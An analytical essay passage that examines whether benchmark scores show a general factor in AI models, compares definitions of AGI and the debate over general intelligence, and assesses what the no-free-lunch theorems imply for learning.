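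Other samples have produced similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, which may all measure much the same thing.

### Time, size and shared training data

Human test-takers of the same age are broadly comparable, whereas AI models come in generations, each better than the last. The improvement between generations can create a general factor by itself. Suppose older models average 40 on each of two benchmarks and newer ones average 80. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated between the benchmarks. With equal numbers of old and new models, the difference between generations contributes a variance of 20² = 400 on each benchmark, and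 the differences within generations contribute 10² = 100. The correlation across all models is therefore 400/500, or 0.8.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. He used July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Across twelve benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks had in common. This figure is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's, which is a share of all the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor scores. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent.

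The fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better at many things.

Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems and found that one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance. He regards this factor as largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in humans.

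Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size, and credits it with removing the dominant factor. In this model the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance. But a version without size gives almost the same result, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Both versions correct for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a scale. That correction, rather than size, seems to have removed the dominant factor.

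Training data are harder to adjust for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more of it will probably know more law, history and mathematics. Developers also tune their models for the same widely reported benchmarks. The resulting correlations would be real, but they might reflect how companies build models more than any general ability in the models.

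### Has the factor started to weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models rose and then fell. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the 546 possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores, or 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time.

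To look for change, he divided the models by release date and used four of the five benchmarks, leaving out advanced science:

| Release period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, companies mostly built larger models of the same kind and trained them on more data. Later, some concentrated on long chains of reasoning, and others on programming or using software tools.

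The last figure cannot support this. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component would arise by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave 64 per cent or more. With only four models, chance would produce such figures more often. He acknowledges that he could not test the result for this period.

A comparison on all five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the earliest period in the table to 77 per cent in the next, and both figures are well above chance. Each period is short, so the trend over time can explain little of the fall. But each period included only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of it. Some benchmarks may also have become too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and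 partly random, which lowers correlations even if the models have not specialised.

Krakauer's counts of correlations also vary. Krakauer reports that all 28 correlations between benchmarks were positive. That is the right number for eight benchmarks (8 × 7 / 2), but one passage gives it for six, which have only 15 pairs. Another passage gives 15 for the set of five, which has 10. These look like slips, and they don't affect the claim that all the correlations are positive. But at least one correlation, between programming and a hard test of general knowledge, is practically zero (0.04).

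Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that the general factor conceals trade-offs between abilities. However, removing the first component almost guarantees a negative average. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs, though particular pairs may still reflect real ones.

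### One number for every model

The research organisation Epoch AI assumes a single dimension in order to compare models that have taken different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

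where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If C is 4.6 points higher, it should score 59 per cent on a benchmark with α = 0.08 and 72 per cent on one with α = 0.21.

Epoch AI fixed the index's scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a model with 150 points is not 15 per cent more capable than one with 130. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

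In Zhu's data, a plain average of eleven benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variance in a twelfth that measured work-related skills. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, so a single number predicted almost as well, at least among the models and benchmarks he examined.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI finds that the first component of its own, more varied collection of benchmark scores explains only about half of the variance. The second component, which is barely distinguishable from chance, separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because most of the models with this pattern were versions of Claude.

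The article describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and models get better at all of them only because developers pay for work on each one. The article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

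The deep world corresponds to Spearman's explanation of *g*. The contingent world has no close equivalent among theories of human intelligence, because no company decides how much to invest in each of a person's abilities. A high score on existing benchmarks is a good reason to expect success on a task that nobody has trained the model for if the world is deep, but a much weaker reason if it is contingent.

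### AGI as a human profile of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the psychologists' CHC theory. Their definition depends on how good a single system is at each ability, not on whether the abilities correlate, so it avoids the problem with the calculators.

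Testers score a system on ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They adapt tasks from human intelligence tests and add up the results, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures do not describe the best systems of 2026.

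The scores behind these totals are very uneven. GPT-5 received the full 10 per cent for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experiences. In a person, knowing calculus but being unable to form new memories would suggest a neurological problem, and a psychologist would not try to summarise that person's mind with an IQ score.

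*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that CHC theory supplies the list of abilities but does not determine how to weight them or adapt the tests. Weighting them equally is a choice that affects the score. If storing memories counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 per cent. If storing memories counted for nothing, the score would rise to 63 per cent.

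A taxonomy of human abilities can also miss abilities that matter for machines. Psychologists derived CHC theory from differences between people, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree would barely appear in it. Almost any adult knows that a glass bottle will probably break if it falls on concrete, so asking what happens to the bottle is useless for ranking adults. Hendrycks and colleagues include that question in their test of general knowledge because a machine might get it wrong. They therefore have to go beyond evidence about differences between people, and they cannot use factor analysis of human scores to determine when their list of abilities is complete.

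## Intelligence as a set of specialised abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities and add up the scores to measure how close a system is to general intelligence. Some researchers think general intelligence does not exist, even in people, and that every mind is a collection of specialised abilities. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind by the problems human ancestors had to solve, have given reasons to expect this.

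### The iron law

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) proposes that any mental program that makes a creature clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. The world contains far more structure than a brain can store, so natural selection favoured shortcuts that fit in a brain and still gave useful answers. A shortcut works by ignoring nearly all of that structure, so it can make mistakes. For example, a program that finds faces by looking for two dark spots above a line will also find faces in clouds and electrical sockets.

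Tooby concludes that there can be no master algorithm for intelligence, and that adding neurons or transistors will not produce one. Evolution made intelligence broad by bundling many specialised programs, which he calls "idiot savants". One handles spatial relations, another emotional expressions, another contagion. Each new program lets the bundle handle more problems well. But the bundle also has to pick the right program for each problem, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts. For example, when Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing to safety.

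Tooby does not prove the law, and it is too strong if taken literally. A more reliable memory would help with almost any problem. Positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests would also be surprising if every gain in one ability meant a loss in another. Bundling is a further difficulty for him, because if a brain can choose and combine its programs well enough to solve problems that none of them evolved for, the bundle may be general even though no part of it is.

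### Specialists on a tangled bank

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument in a 2017 essay that he later republished on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single scale that runs from mice through Einstein to something close to omniscience. In the "evolutionary" picture, each intelligence adapts to its own niche, like the plants and insects on the tangled bank that Darwin described at the end of *On the Origin of Species*.

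Hoel asks the reader to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such an organism but not build it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, factors enormous numbers, bluffs at poker and tells funny stories. He bases this on a loose "principle" drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems, rather than on the theorems themselves. He adds that even a mind that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists in each field.

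One reader replied that humans can still be better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only when a design is already as good as it can be. For example, a badly built car can be made both faster and more fuel-efficient, until it is so well designed that improving one means giving up some of the other. The reader saw no evidence that people are anywhere near such a limit.

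Hoel's argument is strongest against a mind that beats every specialist, but AGI in the usual sense only has to match people. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems do well at many tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He now expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### What people cannot learn

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected to the term AGI for years. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he prefers "advanced machine intelligence" because, he says, human intelligence is quite specialised. He gave two arguments for that claim in an older interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*.

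The first is a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut one optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed way. The brain would receive the same information as before, but in a different arrangement. LeCun says the visual cortex would never learn to see as well, even if the operation took place in infancy. Its neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart.

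If he is right, human vision depends on a strong inductive bias, the assumption that neighbouring points belong together. But the visual cortex is only part of a person. An engineer given a scrambled camera could record which pixels tend to change together, use this to work out which ones were neighbours, and write a program to restore the picture.

LeCun's other argument is based on counting functions. Suppose each fibre is either on or off. With three fibres there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. A detector is a function that accepts or rejects each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible detectors. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) detectors. (The transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of detectors, but that is the number of patterns.) LeCun points out that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions.

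This is true of people, but also of every physical machine. A system with 10¹⁵ adjustable bits has at most 2^(10¹⁵) different settings, so it can compute at most that many detectors. The exponent 10¹⁵ has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible detectors, 2^1,000,000, has more than 300,000. The argument therefore shows that no finite system can learn everything, but not that people are more specialised than anything else.

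LeCun thinks people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp. He gives the example of a box of gas, whose temperature and pressure people can measure. The motion of its molecules might contain a great deal of structure that people are not built to perceive, so they treat it as heat. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that people can still learn in a great many domains. LeCun accepted this but replied that people are general only over the things they can grasp, which he does not count as generality.

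*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) extends the argument from vision to human skills. It describes people as extremely good at adapting, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. It cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. The paper argues that people find walking easy because their ancestors' survival depended on it.

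Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player of all time but loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. However, his losses show that people play chess far below the best possible level, not that they are unable to learn it. Carlsen's brain did not evolve for chess, so his skill is also evidence that people can learn things far outside the lives of their ancestors. If the evolved range of human abilities includes chess, calculus and flying aircraft, Goldfeder and colleagues need to specify what it leaves out. They mention echolocation but do not say where the boundary lies.

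### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised. His example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

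Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he described the human brain as an approximate Turing machine, which in theory can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could have invented chess, let alone the Boeing 747.

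Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and they take Hassabis to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given the resources. In their view, people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

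A patient person with enough pencils and paper could in theory carry out any computer program by hand, but many programs would take far too long in practice. At one step a second, a program of a billion steps would take about 32 years, while an ordinary computer could finish it in seconds. Learning a task is harder still than carrying out a program, because the learner also has to find the right program.

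Neither side's standard is much use for telling intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. A 1995 desktop computer could also run any program given enough time and memory, so it comes as close to being a Turing machine as the brain does. LeCun's counting argument, by contrast, implies that no finite system is general. A useful standard would separate a person from Deep Blue. The obvious candidate is the range of tasks a system can learn with realistic time and memory.

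On that standard the two sides hardly disagree. Hassabis accepts that people are specialised to some extent, and Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of incredible things. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the word "general" can describe a range that is wide but limited, as it does in "general practitioner", a doctor who does not treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the choice of word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them. The worry is reasonable, but one can warn against imitating humans without denying that they are general in the ordinary sense.

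LeCun and Hassabis do disagree about how to build human-level AI and how soon it will arrive. LeCun does not think language models will lead to it, and in the December podcast he called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis is more optimistic, but Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he too called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. The Decoder reports that a few months later he thought AGI was possible within five years. These are empirical questions, however "general" is defined.

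### A map of definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them. The table sorts several definitions this way, based on their descriptions.

| Which tasks? | Can already do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Hassabis's reply to LeCun |
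| Anything important | | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
| Anything people can do | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
| Anything important that people can do | OpenAI | |

OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In another discussion, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that people can, which is similar to the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. He therefore uses one standard to define AGI and a different one to argue that brains are general.

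Goldfeder and colleagues then check whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because these describe a limited range of abilities as general. They object that nobody could test whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because the list of tasks would keep growing.

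Their criticism of Legg and Hutter is the weakest of these. Universal intelligence is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The charge of inconsistency is mostly the same dispute over the meaning of words.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

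Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with finite energy, an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will probably do each job worse than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which succeeded because it was designed and trained specifically to predict protein shapes. They also point out that some seemingly general models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they take this as a sign that breadth comes from combining specialists. A user might reasonably reply, as with Tooby's bundle, that the combination is still one system with a wide range of abilities.

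Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish specialising in a task from building in knowledge about it. They accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge. As computers improve, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but Goldfeder and colleagues expect that such a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

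They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing parts. They also favour world models, internal models that let a system predict the results of its actions. But their definition requires neither method.

They acknowledge that their proposal is close to Chollet's. Unlike him, they refuse to call the ability general or to use human performance as the benchmark. They also don't account for priors or experience, so a program with a hidden library of ready-made solutions would score highly for "acquiring" each skill in a second.

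The definition also depends on which tasks outside the human range are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues require usefulness to rule out an endless supply of pointless tasks, but they do not define it. They leave the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards to later work, although that choice determines what the system must be able to learn. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would also have a wider range than any person. Most people would call that general intelligence, and it is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI.

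### Strange intelligence

Other critics keep the phrase "general intelligence" but deny that it names a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there are too many kinds of goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them would be arbitrary. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

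They argue that using humans as the standard does not solve this. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the benchmark. People also depend on a narrow set of conditions. Almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, so people could be called specialised for the same reason that a chess program is.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and very different patterns "strange intelligence". They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered. It can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and can make bizarre mistakes even in a field where it excels. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI may surpass people in many ways without ever going through a stage where its abilities match a normal human's.

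Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two practical conclusions. One is that an odd failure does not refute general ability. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Optical illusions likewise fool almost everyone, and nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

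A good score on one test does not establish general ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but such scores may not correlate with wider abilities in machines, even if they do in people.

Both conclusions are sound as warnings against relying on a single result, but some failures are more informative than others because they cast doubt on a system's successes. Suppose a program answers every question in an arithmetic exam correctly, then fails when someone changes the numbers. It had probably memorised the answers, so its original score is no longer evidence that it can do arithmetic. Being fooled by an optical illusion, by contrast, is no reason to doubt that a person can read a map.

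Many comparisons are still possible without a single scale. Suppose that system A scores 9 in planning and 8 in vision, B scores 4 and 3, and C scores 2 and 9. A ranks above B however the two abilities are weighted, but B ranks above C only if planning has more than three-quarters of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument applies to B and C but not to A and B. They accept something similar when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

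Such clear cases depend on limiting the tasks. Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality implies that no agent does at least as well as a different agent in every computable environment. Saying that people are more intelligent than lizards therefore requires leaving some environments out or giving them less weight.

### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the wider disagreement between realists and pluralists. Realists believe that a single process constitutes intelligence in every system, and that scientists can discover it and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many different processes, that scientists can understand each only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible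 or meaningless.

Many researchers hold views between realism and pluralism. One might believe in a universal process but test abilities separately because nobody yet knows how to measure that process. Realists and pluralists can also interpret the same results differently. When larger AI models improve on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards a single general ability, while pluralists see better pattern matching on tasks that developers have chosen to optimise.

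Desert ants are a good test of the disagreement. An ant keeps track of the direction and distance of each part of its journey, so if it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can head straight back to the nest, 50 metres away. This works well in a featureless desert, but navigating by landmarks works better in a forest full of obstacles. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best for every animal in every place.

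Realists reply that ants and people both solve the problem of finding a good route under uncertainty, and that their methods are different approximations to the same ideal. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "finding a route", and that the ant and the person face different problems because they have different bodies and lives.

The pluralists go too far in denying that an ant and a person can be compared on the same task. An experimenter could release both at the same spot and measure how close each gets to its starting point. This would be a fair comparison even if neither thinks of it as a task. But success by both would not establish the realists' claim that a universal process underlies them, because two systems can solve the same problem by entirely different methods.

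The octopus is a similar case, because much of its neural processing takes place in its arms. Pluralists doubt that one could extract a single algorithm of intelligence from it. Realists can reply that a computation spread over many parts can still be a single computation, as when several computers share a calculation. The octopus is therefore evidence against the idea that intelligence needs a central controller, but not against realism itself.

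Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a difficulty. If any way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving animal is intelligent and the word is useless for telling them apart. They suggest that pluralists might instead compare systems by other properties, such as efficiency, inventiveness or danger to others. But calling one system more inventive than another also requires a standard that applies to both.

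### Measuring generality instead

In a companion paper, the same three researchers propose dropping intelligence from the evaluation of AI. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that users care about how widely and reliably a system performs, and that one can measure this without assuming any hidden trait. They define the generality of a model M as its average performance:

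G(M) = Σ_t Q(t) f(M, t),

where f(M, t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with three engineers who build robots to play sports. The first trains a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot a general "athletic intelligence", but the demands of the three sports conflict. They conclude that only the first engineer succeeds. However, the comparison is unfair because the first engineer was allowed to include polo from the start. That robot might fail just as badly at a fourth sport, and its designer also had to reconcile the conflicting demands of the first three.

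The formula does not avoid the problem of weighting tasks either. It has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, with Q(t) in place of 2^(−K(μ)). One can estimate Q for a particular use, such as answering customers' questions, from records of what people ask. No such records exist for AI in general, so someone has to choose Q.

Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest ones. They therefore add a measure based on work by Hernández-Orallo. Let ψ(h) be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Its spread, S, and its generality, Γ, are

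S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S.

Here are the results for three imaginary systems, with the total success rate, ∫ ψ(h) dh, in the middle column:

| System | Total success | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| A solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond | 2 | 1.22 |
| B solves half of the tasks at each level up to difficulty 4 | 2 | 0.61 |
| C solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond | 1 | 3.46 |

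A and B have the same total success, but A has twice the generality because its successes are less scattered. This matches the intuition that a general system should not fail at easy tasks while solving hard ones. But C has the highest generality, even though A can do everything C can and more. The measure is therefore only sensible for comparing systems with similar total success.

It also requires everyone to agree on which tasks are difficult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's strange intelligences are a problem because a machine may easily do what people find hard. Such a machine will look scattered and specialised on a scale that reflects human difficulty, but on a scale suited to the machine, it might look general and people scattered.

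Whatever the scale, a tester needs a wide sample of tasks. If a system gets every question right on half of all tasks and every question wrong on the rest, a test on one randomly chosen task will give a score of 0 or 100 per cent, however many questions it contains. Testing four tasks reduces the typical error from 50 percentage points to 25. Dhar and colleagues are right that testing n tasks reduces the error by a factor of √n. But they also state a bound implying that enough questions on a single task could remove the error, and that bound does not follow from the earlier steps of their proof.

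Realists can object that an average describes performance but does not explain it. If robots that are good at handball and badminton are usually good at polo too, a common athletic ability could explain why. Dhar and colleagues reply that tasks may make overlapping demands, much as in Thomson's account of mental tests, so a separate ability called intelligence is unnecessary. But predicting how a robot will do at an untested sport would still require knowing which demands that sport shares with the others.

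## Whether the theorems rule out general intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. According to the explainer *What are the "no free lunch" theorems?*, some people go further and argue that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, and that worries about AGI are therefore overblown. All sides accept the proofs but disagree about whether the theorems have much to do with general intelligence.

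### The argument and its weak premise

One can write the argument like this:

1. A generally intelligent system would perform better than chance on average over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.
2. On that average, no system performs better than chance.
3. Therefore, no system is generally intelligent.

Premise 2 is the no-free-lunch result, and the conclusion follows from the two premises. Premise 1 fails because none of the main theories defines intelligence this way. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, Chollet counts only tasks that people can learn, and psychologists who study *g* compare people's scores on mental tests.

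Equal weights make such a difference because almost all possible problems are random. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* illustrates this with a function that someone has made by secretly rolling a die once for each input. Knowing the result of one roll doesn't help in guessing the next, so failing to predict the rolls is no sign of stupidity. Planning in the real world and inventing technology are very different problems. The post describes a hypothetical AI that produces brilliant scientific papers in every field, one every few minutes, and points out that the theorems allow it, though it would have no advantage at guessing dice.

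In another version of the argument, a general intelligence must succeed at every possible problem, not just do well on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem showing that for every learner, there is a task on which it will probably do badly, even though some other learner would do perfectly. General intelligence in this sense is therefore impossible. But Goldblum and colleagues reply that such failures do not matter if the learner never meets those tasks.

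*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, calls the theorems uninteresting for a similar reason: an intelligence only has to perform well in most environments, not all. "Most" has to mean most of the environments that are likely to occur, which again requires unequal weights. If every environment counts equally, no learner performs well in most of them. With 1,000 unseen points and two possible labels, any given learner gets 600 or more points right for fewer than one in a billion of the possible functions.

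### Would the argument rule out people?

The explainer also objects that the argument would make human intelligence impossible. The theorems apply to any procedure that turns data into predictions, whether it runs in a computer or a brain. If people are generally intelligent, the argument must contain a mistake.

This objection works against anyone who thinks that people have general intelligence and machines cannot. It does not refute LeCun or Goldfeder and colleagues, who already deny that people have it. But the conclusion then loses most of its interest, because a machine could match people at everything and still not count as generally intelligent. Most hopes and fears about AGI concern such a machine. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that AI, like humanity, can be very useful without being general.

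The theorems also imply that people do exactly as well as lizards or tossed coins when performance is averaged over all tasks with equal weight. Goldfeder and colleagues would not want to accept this, because they call people excellent at adapting to the tasks that mattered in their evolution. That praise makes sense only if some tasks count for more than others. Their better evidence that people are specialised comes from particular limits, such as finite memory and the inability to echolocate, and does not depend on the theorems.

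### Eight functions with unequal weights

In the earlier example with three points, every learner that predicts c's label from the labels of a and b is right half the time, because the eight possible functions are equally likely. Now let the constant functions, 000 and 111, have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each.

One learner predicts that a repeated label will continue, and the other predicts that it will change. Both toss a coin if a and b have different labels. The table gives the probability of each situation and of a correct prediction in it.

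| Labels of a and b | Probability | Expects repetition, and is right | Expects change, and is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Different | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The learner that expects repetition does better whenever 000 and 111 have a higher combined probability than 001 and 110, whatever the exact weights. The other four functions don't affect the comparison.

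But the mathematics gives no reason to prefer these weights. If 001 and 110 had a probability of 1/4 each and the others 1/12, the learner that expects change would be right two-thirds of the time. More generally, Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour one learning algorithm over another as the reverse. Anyone who expects repetition therefore needs a reason to think the world is repetitive.

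The reason need not be strong. A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that a prior under which all policies do equally well should not influence the choice of policy. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that all eight functions are equally likely, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the weights that favour constant functions. Expecting repetition is then right 50.17 per cent of the time and expecting change 49.83 per cent, so even this slight belief in structure favours expecting repetition. But someone who believed in the opposite weights could argue the same way for expecting change, so one still has to find repetition at least slightly more likely than change.

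The post also discusses sequences on which even Solomonoff's ideal method would do worse than chance forever. Another commenter gives a recipe for defeating any predictor, which is to always continue with the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. If the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the recipe produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which almost any other learner could easily predict. The sequence that defeats Solomonoff's method is one that no program can print, because the method's total error is limited on every sequence that a program can print, so a world that defeated the method forever would have to be incomputable.

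### Learning when simple functions are more likely

Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with a prior based on Solomonoff's, under which a function is more likely if a short program can produce its labels. They prove that when there are two possible labels, some learner has an average loss below 1/2 under this prior. The proof requires that the set of points be large enough and that the learner see the labels of all but a fixed number of them.

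The proof uses a very crude learner. If every training label is 1, it predicts 1 for all the remaining points. Otherwise, it predicts the same label for every point, choosing the one that is right more often on average, so it does no worse than chance. The function that labels everything 1 keeps at least a fixed probability as the number of points grows, because its program stays short. A function with exceptions among the unseen points becomes less and less likely, because its program must also specify where the exceptions are. The learner is therefore almost always right when every training label is 1.

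Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak". It establishes only that the average loss is below 1/2, perhaps by very little. They also study a better learner, which chooses the simplest function that fits the training labels. Suppose that the points are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and that each string's label is its first digit. If the learner sees only the strings from 0000 to 0111, all the labels are 0. The simplest function is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very likely find the right rule and make no mistakes. (With only sixteen strings, an odd choice of reference machine could spoil the example, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear for natural machines once there are more than about 1,000.)

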